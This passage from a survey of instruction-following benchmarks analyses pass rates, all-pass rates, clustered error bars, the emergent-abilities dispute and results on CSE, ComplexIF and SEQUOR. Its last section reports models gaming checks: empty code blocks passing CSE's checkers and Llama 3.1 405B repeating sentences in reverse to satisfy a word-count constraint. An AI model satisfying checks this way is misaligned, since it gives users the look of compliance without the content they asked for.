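Only measurement can show whether a model's failures are independent, and a mix of easy and hard prompts complicates the comparison between separate and joint scores. Suppose a model meets all three constraints on every easy prompt, and on hard prompts meets each one 80% of the time, independently. If half the prompts are hard, each separate rate is 90%, but the all-pass rate is 75.6%, not the 72.9% obtained by multiplying the three separate rates. The failures cluster on the hard prompts even though, within each group, no constraint affects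 another.

Publishing only the average of the separate rates loses some of this information. The lower limit on the all-pass rate stays the same, since it depends only on the sum of the separate rates, but the upper limit becomes looser. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 80.6% on TravelPlanner's eight commonsense constraints. That average alone would allow an all-pass rate of up to 80.6%, but the model's low rate on minimum stays limits it to about a third. The actual all-pass rate was 15.2%. Eight independent constraints at 80.6% each would give a similar rate, 17.8%, but this isn't evidence of independence, because the model's actual rates were very uneven, and uneven rates have a smaller product than equal rates with the same average.

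### When the rates don't show what to fix

A developer who wants to raise the all-pass rate has to choose which constraint to work on, and the separate pass rates and the all-pass rate together may not be enough to decide. *From Pareto to Preference* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much can be inferred from these rates. In their system, a language model writes and revises small programs that decide how much computation to spend on mathematics problems. Each program has to satisfy a user's minimum accuracy, maximum delay and maximum cost. After every test, the language model receives the separate pass rates, the all-pass rate and other feedback, and writes a new version. Wang and colleagues score whole runs through a set of problems, but their mathematics applies equally to single answers.

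The useful quantity is $H_i$, the share of answers that fail constraint *i* and nothing else. If a developer perfects constraint *i* without changing any other verdict, exactly these answers become full successes. For three constraints *i*, *j* and *l*, the limits are:

$$\max(0,\ r_j+r_l-1-J)\ \le\ H_i\ \le\ \min(1-r_i,\ r_j-J,\ r_l-J)$$

The upper limit holds because the answers in question all fail *i*, and because they meet *j* and *l* without being full successes. The lower limit comes from the smallest possible overlap between the answers that meet *j* and those that meet *l*. With three constraints at 90% and an all-pass rate of 80%, the formula allows any value from 0 to 10 percentage points. Here are three ways for 100 answers to produce those same four figures:

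| Where the failures fall | All-pass rate after perfecting A | After perfecting B | After perfecting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails alone in 10 answers; B and C fail together in another 10 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| B fails alone in 10 answers; A and C fail together in another 10 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Each fails alone in 5 answers; all three fail together in another 5 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In the top row, work on B alone would gain nothing, but work on B and C together would gain ten points. A developer can't tell this case from the others using the summary figures, but can do so from the full table of verdicts by counting the answers in which each constraint is the only failure.

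The summary is enough when the answers always meet one of the three constraints, because the formula then gives exact values for the other two. It also helps when one separate rate equals the all-pass rate. Suppose A and B are at 95%, while C and the all-pass rate are both at 80%. Every answer that meets C must also meet A and B, so perfecting A or B alone gains nothing, while perfecting C gains between 10 and 15 points.

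The separate pass rates and the all-pass rate describe the results less completely as the number of constraints grows. Three constraints allow eight patterns of success and failure, and describing how common each pattern is requires seven independent numbers. The three separate rates and the all-pass rate supply four. With twelve constraints, the rates supply 13 of the 4,095 numbers needed.

Separate results can also hide which of two systems is better. Wang and colleagues construct an example with two programs and three runs each:

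| Run | Program 1: accuracy, delay, cost | Program 2: accuracy, delay, cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 2, 1 | 100%, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 100%, 3, 1 | 100%, 3, 3 |
| 3 | 50%, 1, 3 | 50%, 2, 1 |

The two programs have the same accuracies, delays and costs, but in a different order across their runs, so their separate pass rates are identical whatever limits the user chooses. Suppose the user wants at least 75% accuracy, a delay of at most 1.5 and a cost of at most 2. Program 2 meets all three limits in one run, and Program 1 in none. If the user accepts a delay of up to 3.5, Program 1 meets all three in two runs and Program 2 still in one, so the ranking reverses.

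These invented cases show that the ambiguity is possible, not that it is common. The count of single failures also measures only the opportunity for improvement. Cutting an essay to meet a word limit might remove a required word, and the limits above no longer apply once a repair changes other verdicts. In advice compiled from earlier searches, Wang and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that raising the lowest separate rate will raise the all-pass rate.

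### Four ways to score the same verdicts

To rank models, a benchmark has to turn the verdicts on each answer into a number. The average rule gives credit in proportion to the constraints met, and the all-pass rule gives credit only if all of them are met. A weighted rule gives each constraint its own value. For example, a travel benchmark might assign 0.6 to the budget and 0.1 to each of four other constraints. The weights reflect which constraints matter most, but a plan that breaks the budget and meets everything else still scores 0.4, even if the traveler can't afford it.

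A convex rule lies between the average and all-pass rules, and each additional success is worth more than the one before. Vietnam's national high school graduation examination has used one since 2025. In one part of the exam, each question has four statements that a candidate marks true or false, and the number of correct judgments determines the points:

| Correct judgments | Average rule | Vietnam's convex rule | All-pass rule |
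|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected score from coin flips | 0.50 | 0.306 | 0.063 |

Under the average and weighted rules, a model's overall score depends only on its pass rate for each constraint, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Under the convex and all-pass rules, the score also depends on whether failures occur in the same answers, so the separate pass rates aren't enough to calculate it.

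*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 21 of these exams. The models scored between 0.020 and 0.159 points less per question under the convex rule than they would have under the average rule. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of statements correctly but got all four right in only 81.0% of questions, and it earned 0.884 points per question. More accurate models didn't always lose less. Claude Sonnet 5 judged slightly more statements correctly (93.5%) than Qwen3.5-27B, but lost 0.054 points per question, compared with 0.042 for Qwen.

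A model loses half a point for a single error in a question and one point for four errors in the same question, or a quarter of a point each. It therefore loses the most points when its errors are spread across many questions. At Claude Sonnet 5's level of accuracy, the score could range from 0.869 to 0.932 points per question, depending on how the errors are grouped. Its actual score was 0.881, near the bottom of that range.

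Nguyen and colleagues also convert the loss into a percentile among human candidates. On the 2025 history exam, Qwen3.5-27B drops from the 90th percentile under the average rule to the 77th under the official one. The higher figure compares the model's mark under the average rule with people's marks under the official rule, so it reflects the error caused by using the wrong rule. It doesn't show where the model would rank if everyone were marked under the average rule.

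A scoring rule that rewards complete success doesn't always reward competence. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B got 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right in the four questions and earned 1.75 points. Nguyen and colleagues also submitted the same fixed sequence of true and false for every question, without reading the questions. The sequence got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right, also 11 in total, but earned 2.35 points. Four questions are too few for such luck to even out, and a convex rule makes luck matter more because guessing the last statement correctly, when the others are already right, adds half a point.

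None of these rules is best for every purpose. A user who can't accept a partly correct answer cares about the all-pass rate, while a developer looking for signs of progress may learn more from the average. How well each score distinguishes a better method from noise also has to be measured.

### Error bars when verdicts come in groups

A benchmark with 100 prompts and ten constraints per prompt produces 1,000 verdicts, but it provides less evidence than 1,000 separate prompts would. The ten verdicts on each answer depend on the same prompt and the same text. If the model misreads the prompt, refuses to answer or stops halfway, it is likely to fail several constraints at once.

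Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to allow for this. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on that larger set, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured score. For *n* independent pass/fail verdicts with an average of $\bar{s}$, the standard error is $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. When verdicts come in groups, or clusters, Miller adds a term for each pair of verdicts from the same group. With many verdicts, the result is almost exactly:

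$$SE_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^{\,2}}$$

Here *c* is a prompt, and *n* is still the total number of verdicts. $D_c$ is the number of constraints that the answer to prompt *c* meets, minus the number it would meet at the average rate. When verdicts on the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, these differences are large, and so is the standard error. When the verdicts are unrelated, the standard error is about the same as in the naive formula, which treats every verdict as independent.

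If every prompt has the same number of constraints, a simpler calculation gives almost exactly the same result. It takes the share of constraints met for each prompt and divides the standard deviation of those shares by the square root of the number of prompts.

Suppose the constraint pass rate in the example above is 90%. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. If verdicts from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, it rises to 1.6 points. If every answer either meets all ten constraints or fails all ten, the standard error is 3.0 points, the same as for 100 single verdicts. The 95% interval then runs from about 84% to 96%, compared with 88% to 92% for independent verdicts.

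In Miller's own data, grouping makes a large difference on some benchmarks and hardly any on others:

| Benchmark | What forms a group | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | one mathematics problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

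These groups consist of related questions, not constraints on one answer, so the ratios don't carry over to a constraint benchmark, although the method does. The right group may also be larger than a single prompt. For Dong and colleagues' version of IFEval, error bars should be calculated by treating each set of ten similar prompts as one group.

The all-pass rate has only one verdict per answer, so the ordinary formula for the error bar works if each prompt has one answer and the prompts are unrelated. Under the same conditions, the formula also works for the pass rate of a single constraint, where *n* is the number of prompts that contain that constraint. In a benchmark with many kinds of constraint, *n* can be small, which makes the error bar wide.

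Drawing several answers to each prompt doesn't create new prompts either. Miller advises averaging the scores for each prompt before calculating the standard error. In an example where the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, two answers per prompt reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts.

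A comparison of two models on the same prompts should use the difference between their scores on each prompt. Some prompts are usually easier for both models, and subtracting removes much of this shared variation. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired differences gives half the variance of a comparison that ignores the pairing. The clustered formula also applies here, with differences in place of verdicts. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library that does these calculations from a table of results for individual items. Other researchers can't do them if a benchmark publishes only its final scores.

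### Do abilities appear suddenly, or do scores make it look that way?

The product of separate rates is also central to a dispute about how language models improve. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more did much better. If such jumps are real and unpredictable, tests of small models can't show what larger ones will be able to do.

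Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires *L* tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is $p^L$. This is the independence product from the start of this section, with tokens in place of constraints. For ten tokens:

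| Each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

The top row rises steadily, but the bottom row stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates the effect. At the 50% level, a test of 100 questions has about a 91% chance of yielding no perfect answers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors aren't independent and use the formula as an approximation.

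Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two kinds of arithmetic problem. When they scored exact answers, performance seemed to jump. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers. They also produced artificial jumps in image models' scores by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly.

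Their survey of published claims is less decisive. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those scores.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They found that on six tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answers while their accuracy stayed near chance, which fits Schaeffer's account. But the jumps remained when they rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, so they concluded that exact-match scoring was not a complete explanation.

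The three rescored tasks are weaker evidence than they seem, because partial credit isn't always proportional to how much of an answer is right. Two of the measures, BLEU and ROUGE, compare the words and phrases in an answer with those in a reference text. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both fell sharply after a small rise in the token error rate. BLEU multiplies its scores for sequences of one, two, three and four words before taking a root, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect three-word answer scores zero, since it contains no four-word sequence. This criticism didn't cover BLEURT, a third measure that Wei, Tay and colleagues used.

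Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. They tracked the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of model size. On eight of their twelve test sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematics problems, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This probability also stayed flat before it rose, even though the measure has no threshold.

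Du and colleagues also challenged one of Schaeffer's main pieces of evidence, that the jumps on several BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. This score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. Suppose each question has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore show only that a model has become less overconfident. Du and colleagues suspect that this happened in Schaeffer's results, but they had to guess how Schaeffer's team had scaled the scores.

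The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that abilities appear sharply and unpredictably. Du and colleagues show that scores for some abilities start to improve late but then rise gradually. A late start is enough to make a forecast based on weaker models fail, even if scores never jump.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) disagree with both camps in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models to add long numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times from different random starting points, and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size can see a sudden jump when one model falls in the failing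 cluster and the next larger one falls in the successful cluster.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure. They found the same pattern in 80 partly retrained copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions. The models in one cluster hadn't learned the required answer format and scored close to zero, while those in the other had learned it. This is good evidence that scoring doesn't create every jump, but it comes from small models because training a large one dozens of times would cost too much.

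The later evidence supports the view that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, takes the same position. Researchers don't yet know which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

Benchmarks that check each constraint separately make it easier to tell these cases apart. If every separate pass rate rises steadily and only the all-pass rate jumps, the product of the separate rates is enough to explain the jump. If one constraint's own rate jumps, the product is not enough, but the model may still have improved gradually on that constraint. For example, if a model's essays shrink steadily from 200 words to 90, a pass/fail check will make it seem to acquire the ability to respect a 100-word limit all at once. A closeness score like Vasileva's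 would show the gradual improvement.

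## What tests of many models show

Vasileva tested 15 models on CSE. When a prompt had a single constraint, the models met it 70.7% of the time. With eight constraints, they met 40.7% of the constraints, but only 5.7% of their answers met all eight. With twelve, the two rates were 29.2% and 1.4%. For prompts with *k* constraints, these formulas describe the average decline:

$$\text{constraint pass rate}\approx 72.0\%\times 0.922^{\,k-1} \qquad\qquad \text{all-pass rate}\approx e^{-0.376k}+0.3\%$$

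Each added constraint reduces the constraint pass rate by about 8% of its previous value and the all-pass rate by about 31%. Vasileva fitted the formula for the constraint pass rate to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

The fit is much worse for individual models. The table gives the constraint pass rates of six models and the smallest number of constraints at which fewer than half of each model's answers met every constraint.

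| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | All-pass rate first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 64.6% | 53.8% | 42.4% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

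GPT-5.5 fell from 80.2% at eight constraints to 53.0% at twelve, well below the roughly 72% predicted by its fitted rate of decline. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost most of its score by the fifth constraint and then levelled off near 12%. The smooth average combines curves of different shapes, so another set of models could give a different formula.

The scores also depend on how much each model was allowed to write. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, while Claude 4.7 Opus had 16,384. With the smaller limit, it ranked tenth instead of second.

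### Why the all-pass rate is higher than multiplication predicts

Vasileva attributes the steep fall to nearly independent failures, which would make the chance of meeting every constraint roughly the product of the separate rates. For eight constraints at the pooled rate of 40.7%, that product is 0.407⁸, or about 0.08%. The observed rate is 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

| Assumption about prompts with eight constraints | All-pass rate |
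|---|---|
| Every model meets each constraint 40.7% of the time, independently | 0.08% |
| Each model has its own rate, and its failures are independent | 1.5% |
| As above, with a correlation of 0.067 between every pair of verdicts | 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Differences between models explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5, which meets 80.2% of individual constraints, would meet all eight in 17% of answers, and this raises the average for all 15 models to 1.5%. Differences between kinds of constraint can only lower the predicted rate when constraints are mixed at random, because uneven rates have a smaller product than equal rates with the same average. But CSE's mixtures aren't quite random, because its generator rejects conflicting combinations, so the mix could still explain some of the gap.

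The third row uses Vasileva's measurement of how failures coincide, which calculated phi for 601 pairs of constraints. Phi is a correlation between two pass/fail verdicts that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. Because eight constraints form 28 pairs, even this small correlation raises the predicted all-pass rate from 1.5% to 2.7% under a standard model of correlated verdicts (the beta-binomial).

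Phi probably understates the clustering in some models, because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair. In a few models, many constraints fail together for a reason unrelated to the constraints themselves. If a model leaves out the tags that should mark its final answer, the checkers evaluate the whole response, including any visible reasoning. The extra text can break a word limit, a letter ban and a sentence count at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. The other twelve models used them at least 90% of the time. Refusals have a similar effect. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible prompts they failed.

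GPT-5.5's failures also cluster in some of its answers, although it usually used the tags. With six constraints, it met 85.8% of them. If failures were independent, it would have met all six in 40% of answers. It actually did so in at least 50%, since its all-pass rate first fell below 50% at seven constraints.

Vasileva also compared the all-pass rate with a prediction from each constraint's own rate, and found that the models' advantage over the prediction shrank from 26.4 points at one constraint to 1.1 at eleven. With one constraint, the advantage should be zero, because no other constraint can fail at the same time. The 26.4 points are close to the difference between the models' score on single constraints (70.7%) and their constraint pass rate over the whole benchmark (42.8%). Vasileva therefore seems to have based the predictions on rates averaged over all prompt sizes, which are too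 low for short prompts and too high for long ones. This would make the advantage shrink even if the clustering of failures stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that failures become independent as prompts get longer.

### Third by one score, eleventh by the other

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks third on CSE by all-pass rate (39.4%) but eleventh by constraint pass rate (42.1%). Vasileva attributes the small gap between the two rates to the missing tags. The model's clean answers tend to meet every constraint, while its other answers tend to fail many at once.

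Most of the reversal comes simply from how the two scores weight prompts. The constraint pass rate pools all the constraints, so a prompt with twelve counts twelve times as much as a prompt with one. The all-pass rate counts each prompt once. Gemini 3.1 Pro is strong on prompts with few constraints and weak on prompts with many, so the pooled score penalizes it more.

The published rates allow an estimate of the size of this effect. The benchmark's totals are consistent with about 500 prompts for each number of constraints from one to six, and 180 for each number from seven to twelve. These counts reproduce the published constraint pass rates of 14 of the 15 models to within a percentage point. Prompts with seven or more constraints would then make up about a quarter of the prompts but half of the constraints. Weighting each prompt equally would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's constraint pass rate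 from 42% to about 56% and move it from eleventh place to roughly fifth.

Giving each prompt equal weight also raises DeepSeek V4 Pro's constraint pass rate, from 22.4% to about 35%, so many of its answers were partly right. Its two published rates are both 22.4%, which makes it look as if every answer met all of its constraints or none. A benchmark can avoid this problem by comparing the two rates only among prompts of the same size, or by giving each prompt the same weight in both.

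### Which constraints fail first

With each added constraint, structural constraints, such as an exact number of sentences or paragraphs, lost twice as large a share of their original pass rate as lexical ones, such as a required word (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.3). Models always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so in 40% of answers over the whole benchmark. For required words, the figures were 98% and 80%.

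These categories are rough. CSE classes the acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, as lexical, but its pass rate fell from 99% to 50%. An acrostic also fixes the number of sentences, so a single missing sentence breaks both the acrostic and the exact sentence count. Failures of these two constraints were therefore much more strongly correlated than those of most pairs (phi of 0.50).

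Vasileva suggests that the fastest declines occur on constraints that require a model to keep track of something throughout the answer. The evidence is a correlation of −0.58 between a constraint's rate of change and the difference between its closeness score and its pass rate, which is large when models often nearly comply. The correlation fits this explanation, but it would also appear if some constraints gave models more chances to fail, as the ban on repeated words does.

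The ban on using a letter is an exception to the pattern. It has one of the largest differences between closeness and passing, yet its pass rate in prompts with eight or more constraints was 95% of its rate when it was the only constraint. When models broke this ban in the text itself, 70.6% of the first violations came in the first fifth of the response.

On the deliberately impossible prompts, the models made consistent choices. If a required word contained a banned letter, they usually kept the word and broke the ban. If a prompt both banned digits and required numbers written as digits, they usually left the digits out. In a few cases they kept the constraint that took more work. For example, in only three prompts, every animal in an ordering puzzle had an "r" in its name and the prompt banned that letter; 33% of answers satisfied the puzzle constraint and 7% satisfied the ban.

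### ComplexIF: success falls, but each constraint gets no harder

In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which the user adds constraints at different turns. Only the last response is scored, and it must meet every constraint stated so far. One part of the benchmark has 1,245 tasks with one to three constraints checked by code. The other has 1,471 tasks with up to 20 requirements, such as keeping a persona, judged mostly by language models.

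| Constraints in the code-checked tasks | Constraint pass rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% |

As in CSE, the all-pass rate falls quickly as constraints are added, but it stays above the rate expected if passing each constraint were independent of passing the others. At three constraints, it is about twice that rate. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between tasks, since some are hard in every respect. In a subset of 1,168 tasks, 36% were not solved by any model.

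Unlike in CSE, the constraint pass rate doesn't fall as constraints are added. This may be partly because the team kept a task only if a strong model (GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6) met all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. A very hard constraint is more likely to pass this filter alone than with two others, so tasks with more constraints may contain easier ones. The rise in the pass rate from 33.4% with one constraint to 40.1% with two suggests such a difference, because adding a second constraint is unlikely to make the first easier.

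Gemini 3.1 Pro led the code-checked part by both measures, meeting 61.6% of constraints, with an all-pass rate of 48.4%, so its low constraint pass rate on CSE is not a general weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 led the judged part, where it met every requirement in 76.5% of tasks. Using a different judge changed a model's score in that part by five to nine points but hardly changed the models' ranking.

Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF partly because older benchmarks no longer separate the best models. They describe frontier models in 2026 as near perfect on IFEval. On TravelPlanner, a search method by Lee and colleagues had already scored 100% in 2025. IFBench, from which ComplexIF takes its code-checked constraints, left more room for improvement. In a 2026 run of seven open-weight models with their reasoning mode off, the best, Gemma 4 31B, met every constraint in 51.0% of IFBench prompts, compared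 with 27.5% on ComplexIF. The run included no proprietary models, so it doesn't show how well the strongest systems do on IFBench.

### Do constraints interfere with each other?

Vasileva concludes from the low value of phi that constraints don't interfere with each other and that failures accumulate. Anand and Chattaraj reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini up to 20 instructions at once. With one instruction, all three models had constraint pass rates of about 96%. With 20 instructions, the rates fell to 60%, 43% and 20%, respectively. They attribute the decline to conflicts between pairs of instructions.

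Impossible combinations account for only part of this fall. Leaving out four instructions (JSON output, the code fence, all lowercase and one of the two length limits) removes all 15 logically impossible pairs. If there are no other contradictions, a perfect model could therefore meet at least 16 of any 20 instructions, or 80%.

The two works also measure different things. Phi measures how strongly failures on two constraints are correlated, and it can be low even when the constraints make each other harder to meet. Suppose a model always meets constraint A or constraint B when a prompt contains only one of them, but when a prompt contains both, it meets each in half of its answers, independently. Each constraint has made the other harder, but phi is zero because failing one doesn't change the chance of failing the other. The falling constraint pass rate in CSE is evidence that adding constraints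 makes the others harder to meet.

Anand and Chattaraj test for this kind of interference by comparing how often a model meets two instructions together with the product of its rates when each appears alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always produced exactly five bullet points when that was the only instruction, and always included a section of assumptions when that was the only instruction, but it never did both in one answer. For about 12% of the 216 possible pairs, the rate of meeting both instructions was significantly lower than the product of the separate rates.

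Such pairs are unlikely to explain most of the decline. GPT-5-mini had the fewest of them (23, compared with 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash) but lost the most, and Anand and Chattaraj attribute its decline to the accumulation of constraints. In each model, these pairs were also outnumbered by pairs that did better together than predicted, such as instructions that gave named sources a natural place in the answer. The evidence therefore fits a general decline in performance as constraints are added, along with a limited number of pairs that are especially hard to combine.

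### What raised the scores

Vasileva tried three ways to raise the all-pass rate, each on three models. The first was an instruction to plan before writing, tested against a control group with the same larger token limit but no such instruction. Planning made no consistent difference, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with it, its all-pass rate dropping below 50% at seven constraints instead of eight. The larger token limit mattered more, moving DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three constraints to five without any planning instruction.

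In the second test, each model had to check and revise its own answer without any information from the checkers. The all-pass rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus.

The third test was resampling, which drew up to five answers per prompt. At the prompt sizes where it helped most, it raised the all-pass rate by 22 to 24 points. If every draw had the same independent chance of success, the gain would have been 51 to 54 points. Such a shortfall arises when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 60% chance on half of the prompts and no chance on the rest. Its average is 30%, and at least one of five independent draws at 30% would succeed 83% of the time. But the model would solve just under 50% of the prompts, nearly all of the first half and none of the second.

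Longer reasoning helped more consistently on ComplexIF. Turning on reasoning mode raised Qwen3.5 27B's all-pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%, and GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at low effort to 23.1% at high effort. The longer reasoning used several times as many tokens. The main ComplexIF ranking compares proprietary models that had reasoning on with open-weight models that mostly had it off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B would have scored above Claude Opus 4.6's 31.5%.

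Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the instructions in prompts by grouping them by type, merging overlapping ones and adding a note on which should take priority in a conflict. For prompts with eight to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's constraint pass rate by 11.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3, but had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reordering the instructions or padding the prompt to the same length did little for the two weaker models. Vasileva argues that restructuring a prompt doesn't help, but her test only added an instruction to plan.

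This is good evidence that wording matters for some models, but not that rewriting the prompt produces more responses that follow every instruction. Every prompt with 20 of the 22 instructions contains at least two that can't both be followed, so its all-pass rate is always zero. A priority note can raise the constraint pass rate by getting the model to drop one instruction and follow several others.

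Anand and Chattaraj also report that weaker models gained more, with a correlation of −0.85 across nine models. Part of that correlation could be due to chance. The gain is the second score minus the first, so a model whose first score was low by chance will tend to show a larger gain.

### Constraints over a long conversation

A user may state a constraint once and expect it to apply for the rest of a conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep following such constraints, using 11 models and 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The constraints came from real chats, and GPT-OSS 120B judged each response. A turn counts as a success only if the response meets every constraint in force at that point, so the score is an all-pass rate for that turn.

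| How the constraints arrive | Average fall from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the first turn | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One, then a second and a third later | 63% | 40% |

The best model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the only proprietary one tested. The largest fall in accuracy is partly due to an easier start, because those conversations begin with a single constraint. In a fairer comparison, which starts once all three constraints are in force, models did worse if the constraints had been added one at a time than if they had all been given in the first turn. When a new constraint replaced an old one, accuracy returned to its starting level but then fell again, often faster than before.

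ComplexIF showed no such decline between four and ten turns, and models followed early constraints as often as recent ones. Accuracy in SEQUOR could fall within five turns of a new constraint, so conversation length alone doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the earlier responses in ComplexIF are fixed and were written by a strong model. In SEQUOR, each model is given its own earlier responses and may repeat the lapses in them. Neither team tested this explanation.

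The judge makes SEQUOR's absolute scores uncertain. In a test on answers written to satisfy a constraint, it rejected 11.5%. If these were all false rejections, and independent, about 31% of responses that met three constraints would fail at least one check. The decline over a conversation is more reliable, provided the judge's error rate stays the same from turn to turn. (One of the two models that wrote the test answers, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was among the top systems on an IFBench leaderboard in February 2026.)

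CSE, ComplexIF and SEQUOR use different tasks and ways of checking, but all show that models meet every constraint less often as constraints accumulate. Their results differ on whether each constraint also becomes harder to meet. Newer models have appeared since these tests, so the general pattern is more likely to last than the number of constraints at which a particular model fails.

### Answers that meet the constraint but lose content

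Copying sentences was another shortcut, besides the empty code blocks that passed CSE's checks. One constraint requires a series of sentences whose word counts are the same forwards and backwards. Llama 3.1 405B repeated its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, which guaranteed a match. Such copying accounted for 83% of its passes on this constraint. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote seven different sentences and failed because two of the three pairs differed by one word.

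A constraint can also make an answer worse. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave seven models 40 questions, with and without a simple rule such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". The models followed most of the rules more than 90% of the time. But judges that compared the two answers side by side rated the constrained ones 14% to 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model and the judge.

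Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also had GPT-4o list the factual claims in each unconstrained answer and look for them in the constrained one. In a sample of 192 pairs from three models, only 49.8% of the claims appeared in the constrained answers. Ten human evaluators also found that coverage and helpfulness fell more than readability did. When bullet points were banned, answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims. The constrained answers may have replaced some of the missing claims with other valid ones, which this method doesn't measure.

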